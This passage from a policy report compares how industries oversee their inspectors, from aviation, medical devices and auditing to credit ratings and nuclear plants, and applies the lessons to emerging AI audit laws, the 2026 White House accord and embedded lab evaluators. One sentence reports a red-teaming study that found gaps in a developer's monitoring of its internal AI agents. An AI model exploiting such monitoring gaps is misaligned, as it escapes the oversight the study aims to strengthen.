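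These counts do not show how common independent checks are in practice. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents that described the systems in detail, many of the papers were also about other subjects, one person did the main coding, and developers may have unpublished safeguards. The review does show that a buyer could learn little about independence from public documents. Shi and DiFranzo recommend that developers state who or what validates an action, what evidence the validator receives, how that differs from the agent's own evidence, and what happens when the check fails. Michigan's agency would have had trouble answering the last question, because MiDAS continued to make fraud findings after the agency's judges had repeatedly rejected them.

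## How other industries have overseen their checkers

Michigan's benefits agency could keep using MiDAS because it did not have to act on its judges' rulings. Industries that depend on private inspectors have faced similar problems for decades, and most have responded by giving an outside body power over the inspectors.

### The accreditation chain

A company that makes electric kettles may need proof that they are safe before shops will stock them. It hires a *certification body*, usually a private firm, which tests the kettle, inspects the factory and issues a certificate. A national *accreditation body* assesses the certification body by reading its files and watching its inspectors work. The accreditation body must meet an international standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and assessors from other countries' accreditation bodies visit to check that it does, a process called *peer evaluation*. Accreditation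 bodies that pass can join a mutual recognition arrangement. According to UKAS, the British accreditation body, members treat one another's certificates as technically equivalent.

Since January 2026 the top organisation has been Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), which combines two older associations. One of them, the IAF, says that regional groups still support the peer evaluations and that evaluators examine these groups too (IAF, 2026). Global ACI exists to organise accreditors' reviews of one another, so oversight ends in a circle, as with Hurwicz's guards.

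Governments are not part of the arrangement. DAkkS, the German accreditor, points out that the arrangement leads to recognition only where states refer to it in law or companies do so in contracts. Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026) explains to regulators how to make such references.

Each level has its own sanction:

- The certification body can suspend or withdraw the kettle's certificate.
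- The accreditation body can suspend or withdraw the certification body's accreditation, or limit it to fewer products.
- Other accreditors can suspend an accreditation body from the arrangement, so that foreign buyers no longer have to accept certificates issued under it.
- A government can stop recognising the arrangement in its laws.

Sanctions near the top of the system are hard to use because suspending a national accreditor would cast doubt on thousands of sound certificates. Its peers therefore have a strong reason to ask for corrections instead. Accreditors and the peers who review them also look mainly at competence and procedure. If the standard test for kettles missed a dangerous fault, every certification body could run the test correctly and every accreditor could approve those bodies.

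### Aviation and the Boeing 737 MAX

*Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) describes the three approvals an American airliner needs. A type certificate approves the design, a production certificate approves the factory, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that each finished aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues all three but, with Congress's encouragement, delegates much of the work to manufacturers. At Boeing, the company's own employees do this work as representatives of the FAA.

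The inspector general who audits the Department of Transportation had warned about the arrangement in *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015), three years before the first of two 737 MAX crashes. The crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

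DOT OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and the Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf were not independent enough. Regulators who checked only whether the process had been followed would have found little wrong.

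Congress changed the law in December 2020. The FAA now approves each delegated employee directly and appoints safety advisers to work with them, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"*. Elias adds that the law bans putting undue pressure on these employees and repeals two earlier provisions that directed the FAA to speed up certification, partly by delegating as much as it could. The law kept delegation in place, as FLYING's *Briefing March 2021* (2021) notes.

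The evidence on the reform is mixed. The law required an expert panel review, which the FAA published in February 2024. After more than 250 interviews, the panel reported that some of Boeing's delegated staff doubted they could raise concerns without retaliation. Boeing had reorganised the unit to protect them, but managers could still punish them through pay or furlough rankings, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024).

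In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, about two months after the aircraft reached Alaska Airlines (DOT OIG, 2024). The inspector general called the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production "not effective", according to FLYING's *DOT Audit*. The FAA had taken back the job of issuing all 737 MAX airworthiness certificates in 2019, so its own inspectors, not Boeing's, had cleared this aircraft. Moving a check from a company to the government removes a conflict of interest, but government inspectors can also miss a fault that earlier work has covered up.

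The FAA then tried a more informative approach. From September 2025, it and Boeing issued airworthiness certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks. Over eight months, their findings about production quality were comparable, and Boeing regained the whole task in July 2026, according to FAA (2026). If Boeing's staff had been much more lenient than the government's, they should have reported fewer faults in aircraft from the same factories. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results, and both groups could have missed the same faults. The comparison also covered only the final check on each aircraft, and an aircraft built exactly to the bad design that caused the MAX crashes would have passed that check.

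The FAA also had a milder sanction than grounding a fleet. After the 2024 accident, it limited Boeing to 38 new 737 MAX aircraft a month, and by summer 2026 it had raised the limit to 47 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). A regulator is more likely to use a penalty it can adjust than one that would stop an industry.

### Medical devices and the PIP implants

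In the European Union, organisations called *notified bodies* assess many medical devices before they go on sale. A national authority designates each notified body, but the manufacturer chooses which one to hire and pays its fees. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which approved its design documents and quality system. PIP then filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in the approved design.

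TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and gave notice each time, which gave staff time to hide the industrial silicone. It did not test the implants or inspect business records, which could have shown that PIP was buying too little medical gel. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. By then, roughly 300,000 or more women had received PIP implants.

The European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the law had not imposed a general duty on notified bodies to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although they did have to act if they had evidence that a device might break the rules. The law had therefore let a notified body approve a factory for years without checking what was in the product. TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it, and French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

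From 2013 the EU required *joint assessments*, in which experts from the European Commission and other member states help the national authority examine a notified body. Manufacturers could hire a notified body anywhere in the EU, so one lenient national authority could weaken protection in every country. Outside assessors make such leniency harder to hide. A 2017 regulation also requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers of higher-risk devices unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples. Surprise visits address the fault in the PIP audits, and the successful trial in Gujarat also used unannounced repeat measurements.

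The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from about 80 to fewer than 60 within several years. This suggests that the new assessments drove some out, although others may have left because the work had become less profitable. But too few notified bodies were ready to apply the 2017 regulation, and in 2023 the EU postponed deadlines for many older devices, in some cases to the end of 2028. The effect on patient safety is harder to judge, because closer monitoring can raise the number of known faults even while devices improve.

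### Company accounts after Enron

The American energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after using partnerships to hide debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, so a strict audit would have put both fees at risk.

Under a system that dated from the 1970s, large audit firms periodically reviewed each other's procedures, and no large firm had ever failed a review. Deloitte gave Andersen, Enron's auditor, a favourable report at about the time Enron collapsed. A reviewer had little reason to be harsh, because another large firm would soon be reviewing it.

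The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can discipline them. Its staff inspect the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Its money comes from a levy on public companies and brokers, so no audit firm can cut its budget. The Act also stopped auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit. But each company still chooses and pays its auditor, through a committee of its directors.

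### What the inspections changed

Some foreign governments kept PCAOB inspectors out, which lets researchers compare auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. The two groups looked alike before inspections began. Afterwards, the auditors open to inspection reported serious weaknesses in their clients' financial controls more often, and their clients manipulated earnings less. They also issued more "going concern" opinions, which warn that a company may not survive.

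These results suggest that the prospect of inspection improves audits, though the going-concern warnings are doubtful evidence. Aobdia used the board's inspection data in *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality* and found that audits with such warnings were more likely to contain deficiencies. Auditors may have issued the warnings partly to protect themselves.

The published inspection reports seem less useful for comparing the largest firms. Zhang and Gunny found, in *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality*, that among firms inspected every three years, a seriously deficient report was associated with signs of worse auditing, such as clients having to correct their accounts more often. The results conflicted for firms inspected annually, which include the largest. Inspections could still have improved all of the largest firms, even if the reports don't show which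 was best.

### The PCAOB in 2026

The main published measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor approved the accounts without enough evidence. The accounts in those audits were not necessarily wrong. The table shows the combined share for the "Big Four" firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* gives the figures up to 2024, and its *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* gives the last one.

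| Inspection year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deficient audits | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

The fall to 8% came as the board was changing. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, removed four of the board's five members, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. CFO Dive reports that the SEC also cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362 million, and the chair's pay by 52%. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that disciplinary cases had already fallen from 51 to 37 in 2025 and that penalties had halved.

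George Kramer, who worked in the board's legal office for 12 years, doubts that audits improved so much. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he puts the odds at about one in 14,000 that chance alone explains the fall from 20% to 8%. He notes that the board dated the four reports up to nine weeks apart, though all four had the same date a year earlier. EY's report came last, and its rate had fallen from 28% to 5%. Kramer thinks the most plausible explanation for the spread of dates is that the board, or perhaps the SEC, removed findings after firms objected, but he admits that this is speculation.

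Ruling out chance does not show whether auditors improved or inspectors became more lenient. If 20% of audits were still deficient but inspectors now missed or dropped 60% of those cases, they would also report 8%. The rate was only 12% in 2020, so 8% is less unusual than it looks next to more recent figures. The board selects most audits for inspection based on risk, so a change in its selection could also have moved the rate.

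Other results are mixed. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the board saw improvement across a broad range of firms, which is consistent with both better auditing and softer inspection. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, credits them with meaningful progress. However, Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that, among audit regulators around the world, the share of inspected audits with at least one finding rose slightly in 2025.

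Outsiders cannot settle the question, because the law keeps draft reports and firms' objections confidential. Criticisms of a firm's quality controls also stay private unless the firm fails to address them within 12 months. PCAOB (2026) applied this rule to two reports in September. Kramer suggests that companies ask their auditors what changed between the draft and the final report, and that Congress investigate.

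The board still has power over audit firms. O'Bannon (2026) reports in *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* that the board revoked 97 registrations in November 2026, the most it has ever revoked at once. Its chair also plans to overhaul inspections, according to Cohn (2026) in *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*. The levy protects the board from the firms it inspects, but not from the SEC, which approves its budget and can replace its members.

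### Credit ratings

A credit rating tells investors how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid rating agencies to grade them. If one agency would not give the top grade, AAA, the bank could go to another, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes. Many investors relied on the grade, and some regulations required them to. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, according to the official US inquiry into the crisis.

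The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created an office within the SEC to examine every registered credit rating agency each year. It also required federal regulators to remove references to credit ratings from their rules, so that fewer investors would have to rely on them. The Senate had voted to go further and have a board choose the agency that rated each complex security. The final law required the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never put it into practice.

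Issuers still choose and pay the credit rating agencies. Annual examinations can catch an agency that breaks its own procedures, but an agency with lenient procedures can follow them and still give inflated ratings. The lack of another collapse like 2008 is weak evidence that the reform worked, because lenders also tightened their standards and the market for risky mortgage securities shrank.

### Peer review of nuclear plants

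After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant, including staff on loan from other plants, to watch people work. INPO grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It does not publish the grades but shares them with the industry's chief executives, who can see which of their colleagues run the worst plants.

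Most people who have studied INPO consider it a success. In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by 2000 it had fewer than one. INPO wasn't the only reason for the improvement. The government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), also became stricter, and companies with more experience bought some of the weaker plants. INPO and the NRC both failed to notice acid eating into the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. By the time workers found the damage in 2002, the acid had eaten almost through the lid.

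Audit firms had also reviewed one another, with much worse results. A nuclear company has more to fear from a badly run competitor than an audit firm does, because an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason. When the audit firm Andersen collapsed, by contrast, its rivals took over its clients. Most nuclear companies in INPO's early years were also local monopolies, so they could share their mistakes without losing customers.

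INPO also relied on the powers of the NRC and the industry's insurer. For years it criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner's directors a severe assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. The insurer gave companies another reason to cooperate by taking INPO's grades into account.

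### Who has power over the checker

The table shows the arrangements as they stand after the reforms.

| Field | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who inspects the checker | Who can remove it | Who learns of its failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited certification | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | The accreditation body | The accreditation body | Mainly the accreditation body |
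| Aircraft (Boeing's delegated staff) | Boeing, with FAA approval | Boeing | The FAA | The FAA | The FAA, and the public through audits and accident reports |
| Medical devices in the EU | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | The national authority, with a joint assessment team | The national authority | Mainly regulators |
| Company accounts | The company's audit committee | The company | The PCAOB | The company, or the PCAOB by revoking registration | The public, in part |
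| Credit ratings | The issuer | The issuer | The SEC | The SEC | The SEC, and the public through summaries |
| Nuclear plants (INPO) | The industry as a whole | Member companies | No regular outside inspector, though the NRC inspects the same plants | The member companies | Chief executives, the insurer and the NRC |

In the four fields with famous failures, the reforms changed who inspects the checker much more than who chooses and pays it. The Gujarat trial changed both and sharply reduced false reports. The industries may have reformed the wrong thing, but six cases can't prove it. These cases are famous because something went very wrong or unusually well, and many ordinary inspectors paid by their clients may do honest work that nobody writes about. Each reform also made several changes at once, which makes their effects hard to separate.

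A period without major fraud after a reform is also weak evidence that the reform worked. Suppose a fraud as large as Enron's comes to light once every 20 years on average. Even if the reform did nothing, a decade would still have about a 60% chance of passing without one.

Some features of AI make these arrangements harder to copy. An aircraft's type certificate normally remains valid indefinitely, according to Elias, because the approved design changes slowly and the manufacturer needs approval for changes. An AI developer may replace its model several times before a regulator finishes a yearly cycle of inspections.

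There are also very few leading AI developers, so an AI evaluator that offends a large one might lose much of its income, while an auditor with hundreds of clients can afford to lose one. A small industry could help peer review, since nuclear companies also knew one another well, but AI developers compete fiercely and might gain customers from a rival's failure.

AI also lacks settled measures. PCAOB inspectors can compare an audit with written standards, and nuclear companies can count unplanned shutdowns. *Key Institutional Considerations* reports that there are not yet any criteria for accrediting AI evaluators, or institutions to accredit them.

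## AI audit laws and agreements so far

Several governments have begun to write rules for AI auditors, but most of the rules have not yet taken effect. New York City, which has the longest record, has required employers since July 2023 to audit some of the software they use to choose staff.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use software to score or screen people for jobs and promotions in the city. Each year, the employer must have an independent auditor test the software for bias. It must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the software. New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024).

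The auditor calculates how often the software selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. A group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If the software advances 60 of 120 men and 36 of 120 women, the rates are 50% and 30%, so the ratio for women is 0.6. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the software, although the employer might face a claim under another discrimination law.

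Nobody approves the auditors or validates their methods. The employer hires the auditor, who must have no financial stake in the employer or the outcome. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city's rules leave much to the auditor, including how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Access is often poor because most employers lease the software and the law places no duties on the vendor. Wright and colleagues report that employers and their auditors usually cannot see the vendor's training data or how the software works.

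The required measure can miss bias too. If the software gives scores, the auditor reports the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and they include 15 men and 5 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) criticises the audits for relying on measures that do not reflect how employers use the software.

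They also found that counting applicants whose sex or race was unknown might bring many tools' ratios below 0.8. Suppose the software advances 250 of 500 men and 225 of 500 women, a ratio of 0.9. Another 200 applicants did not state their sex, and the software rejected them all. If they were all women, the women's selection rate would be 225 out of 700, or 32%, and the ratio would be 0.64. An auditor without the missing data cannot rule out this worst case.

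Few employers have published an audit. Wright and colleagues had 155 students examine 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every report they could find up to November 2024. They found 44, covering 116 audits and about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. The city keeps no central collection, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the earlier results.

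These low numbers do not prove that employers are breaking the law, which applies only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. One employer may therefore have to audit software that another can use without an audit. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such software, believes the law does not apply, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*.

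Published audit results can look reassuring even when many employers get bad ones, because an employer with a bad result has a reason to keep it private. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% were above 0.8, according to Gerchick and colleagues. But suppose 100 employers audit their software, and 60 get good results and 40 get bad ones. If all 60 publish but only 2 of the 40 do, about 97% of the published results will be good.

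The penalties give employers little reason to publish an audit with a poor ratio. A fine can reach $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. An employer that puts its chance of paying the full amount at 1% would expect to lose less than $5,500 a year by staying silent, while publishing the audit could help somebody win a much larger discrimination claim.

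### A check on the city's enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The review found the enforcement "ineffective", according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

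The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. If all 17 are real, the department missed at least 16 of them, a false acceptance rate of 94% or more. Some of the potential violations concerned the quality of the audit or its data, and others concerned the auditor's independence, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI Consulting, which sells such audits. The department had not followed its formal procedure for these reviews or consulted the city's technology office, though it could have.

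Complaints were not a reliable check either. The comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to report problems with hiring software, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer they were reporting. Real complaints were rare, perhaps because rejected applicants seldom know that software played a part. The comptroller's office concluded that the city could investigate without a complaint but had seldom done so, although Wright and colleagues thought it had no such power.

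The review worked much like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, but it covered only companies that had published audits, so it cannot show what other employers were doing. It also had limited consequences. Timko and Schmidt report that the department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another, and promised better reviews of audits and more use of technical experts. But it declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about, to find out why complaints were so rare, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the comptroller's staff had found. The department cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But with so few complaints and such weak reviews, it would have had little evidence even if non-compliance had been common.

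### State laws passed in 2026

The newer state laws deal more directly with who may audit AI. The table covers four enacted laws and one bill, and draws mainly on *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*.

| Measure | What is checked | Who approves the checker | Who judges the methods | What can follow a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | A large developer's compliance with the Act, and its internal controls | Nobody | Nobody named | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
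| California SB 813 (criteria due by 2028) | The risks of an AI system or model, if a company asks | The state's Government Operations Agency | The agency, when an organisation applies | The organisation can lose its designation |
| California AB 1405 (register due by 2029) | Controls needed to comply with state law | The same agency keeps the register | Nobody named | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General |
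| Connecticut HB 5222 (pilot) | AI systems, against risk standards that the state sets, if a company asks | The Department of Consumer Protection | Not specified, though the state sets the risk standards | The company gets no help from verification in a lawsuit |
| Ohio HB 628 (bill) | Risks that the verifier chooses | The Attorney General | The Attorney General, when granting a licence | The verifier can lose its licence |

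Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful. Legislators there may consider a licensing bill in early 2027, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the Transparency Coalition, which also advised on the Illinois and California bills.

### Illinois requires audits

Illinois is the only state that requires outside audits of AI developers. The law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train *frontier models*, which it defines by the amount of computation used in training. Each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). These thresholds exclude most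 of the harms described so far, such as software wrongly refusing benefits to thousands of people.

From January 2028, an auditor must report each year on whether the company has substantially complied with the Act. The audit is mostly verification. The company chooses the thresholds at which a model's abilities count as dangerous, so it could set them too high and still follow its framework perfectly. The auditor's report must explain any failure to comply and recommend improvements. A bold auditor might use it to criticise the thresholds, but Levi and colleagues describe no requirement to judge them.

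The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and follow generally accepted auditing standards. No authority decides who meets these conditions, so the company hiring the auditor makes the first judgement. The column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) argues that the law describes a profession that does not exist. The standards are also a problem. Accountants have had decades to agree on how to audit a balance sheet, but it is still very hard to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

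Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) confirms that private citizens cannot sue under it. A first fine of $1 million would be at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, so the publicity may matter more than the fine.

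Two other provisions of the law could expose a poor audit. Companies must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and they may not punish employees who disclose violations. If an auditor found full compliance and an employee then revealed that the company had ignored its own framework, the Attorney General would have good reason to question both the company and the auditor.

### California approves auditors

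California has taken almost the opposite approach. Its agency will decide which organisations qualify as IVOs, but no company has to hire one. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text of the law, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026. By January 2028 the agency must publish its criteria and set up a procedure for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. The first designations could come later.

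An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider the applicant's expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay the IVO at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This rule prevents a bonus for a favourable verdict, but a company can still hire a more lenient IVO next time. Gujarat's reform removed this pressure on auditors to be lenient by assigning them at random.

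The grounds for suspension include dishonesty, conflicts of interest, poor records, weak cybersecurity and doubts about competence. The law does not require anyone to measure how often an IVO misses faults. The agency could include a planted-fault test in its criteria, since the law lets it draw on existing standards and expert advice. Otherwise, it would have to judge the proposed methods mostly from written descriptions. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers' advice would be valuable because they would know which tests are easy to pass, but they would also have an interest in which tests the agency chooses.

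AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 anyone who sells or conducts audits of compliance with California's AI laws must first join a public register. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate it. Registered auditors must avoid interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and they may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. The final version lets them apply as soon as the audit ends, so an auditor hoping for a job could still soften a report.

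Registration gives the state a way to exclude an auditor who has behaved badly, but it is not by itself evidence of competence, because the summary mentions no test of skill. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the requirements because the California Board of Accountancy already oversees them, and the board must investigate if the agency reports a violation.

There is a reasonable case for approving auditors before requiring audits, as California has done. If a state required audits before there were enough competent auditors, companies would have to hire incompetent ones. The danger is that no companies will use the approved auditors, or that only those expecting a good result will. Illinois has the opposite problem, because developers must hire auditors but no authority has approved any. A developer could reduce both problems by choosing a California-approved IVO for its Illinois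 audit, but neither state requires this.

### Legal rewards for passing

Companies need some incentive to undergo voluntary checks. Connecticut plans to choose up to five IVOs, and companies that pass their checks will get what the law calls "evidentiary support" in civil cases. In California, a company sued over harm from its AI can cite an audit carried out to a recognised standard, which the court must treat as relevant but not conclusive.

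Under an early version of SB 813, summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model. The injured person would have had to prove otherwise. A stronger legal benefit would encourage more companies to seek an assessment, but it would also make lenient assessors more valuable to them. Banks had a similar reason to look for generous credit ratings before 2008. California's later, weaker version lets a court consider how good the audit was before giving it any weight.

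Unlike the other measures, Ohio's bill would let the state revoke a verifier's licence because its methods had become obsolete, even if the verifier had behaved honestly. This is useful because a test that exposed faults in last year's AI models may miss those in this year's. But the bill would also let verifiers choose which risks to assess, so a company could pick a verifier that ignored its worst risk.

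### Federal proposals

Two proposals in Congress would make assessment compulsory and have approved assessors carry it out. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have independent verification organizations (IVOs) audit frontier models for catastrophic risks twice a year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Department of Commerce, would license most IVOs. The FRONTIER AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, would also require an assessment every six months. The Department of Commerce would license the assessors, and CAISI would develop the frameworks and standards for testing.

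*Key Institutional Considerations* notes that the discussion draft would protect IVOs from lawsuits, except those over wilful misconduct. This protection might attract careful firms to a field where one mistake could otherwise bankrupt them. However, a firm that carelessly passed a dangerous model would owe nothing to the people the model harmed. The draft would also override some state AI laws, possibly before anyone could learn from them.

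Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated its own draft bill. It would have the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. If an assessor found that a company's safeguards were weak but couldn't show that the risk was imminent and catastrophic, the company could carry on as before.

None of these proposals is law. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump opposed federal legislation in September 2026 and Congress was at an impasse.

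### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the Trump administration obtained a voluntary agreement from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, keep internal controls, bring in outside assessors and have an independent committee of the board review progress. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but the administration announced no way to enforce them.

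On 3 December the White House published deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

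The auditors may therefore start a month before the companies have settled the standards they are to audit. An auditor that helped shape the standards could catch weak ones early, but it would then be assessing its own advice. The companies have not set a date for finishing an audit.

Audit firms have complained that the accord contains no rules for them. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), an opinion article for Fortune, Desai objects that the accord does not specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. She gives the example of a firm that helped design a company's controls, agreed to a narrow audit of them and then issued a favourable report that customers mistook for a general endorsement.

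Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in rules that favour accredited firms. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary by another auditor, argues that a credible market would protect the public and also benefit careful auditors, by stopping careless ones from undercutting them. The complaint is still sound, because a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with any firm it likes, and the agreement gives nobody outside the company the power to reject its choice.

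If an auditor finds a serious fault, the company's own team is supposed to fix it while the board committee oversees the response. Directors have a duty to the company, and a committee that delayed a profitable model could face pressure from the rest of the board. A government could still use its other powers in an emergency, but the accord does not specify when.

### Evaluators inside the companies

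Two of the companies have given outside evaluators unusually close access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

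OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Close access lets evaluators see evidence that ordinary users don't, such as records of how a company uses its models internally. METR used such access for *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), which reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored the AI agents it used inside the company.

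Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside large banks. The two have similar access, but bank examiners work for a government regulator that can order a bank to change, whereas METR depends on an agreement with the company and can only report what it finds. *Key Institutional Considerations* warns that independent evaluation still relies on the goodwill of a few developers. It adds that the small pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with the developers' staff, and that the two groups often share friends, professional contacts and ideas about which risks matter.

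The redaction terms create another problem, because a reader who sees a blank passage cannot tell whether it hid a trade secret or the most important finding. California's law handles this better for the annual reports that IVOs must file. An IVO that removes something must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and must keep the full text for five years, so someone could compare the two versions in a dispute. Delays also matter, because a report that appears three months late may describe a model that the company has already replaced.

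No outside body approves these evaluators or tests how often they miss problems. Having several organisations examine OpenAI could provide a partial check, but only if they study some of the same subjects. Otherwise, none of them could notice what another had missed.

### The government's own testers

A public testing body could avoid dependence on the companies, but it also has to be independent of politicians. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, describes the centre as an independent division of the Department of Commerce, but says officials there had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House.

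An administration has legitimate reasons to want information from its own experts, especially about a model that might threaten national security. The report does not show that anyone changed a test result. But an informal arrangement is hard to oversee, because it may leave no record of what the White House asked for. This administration has also negotiated a voluntary agreement with the leading developers, and might find it awkward if a government test showed that one of them had broken it.

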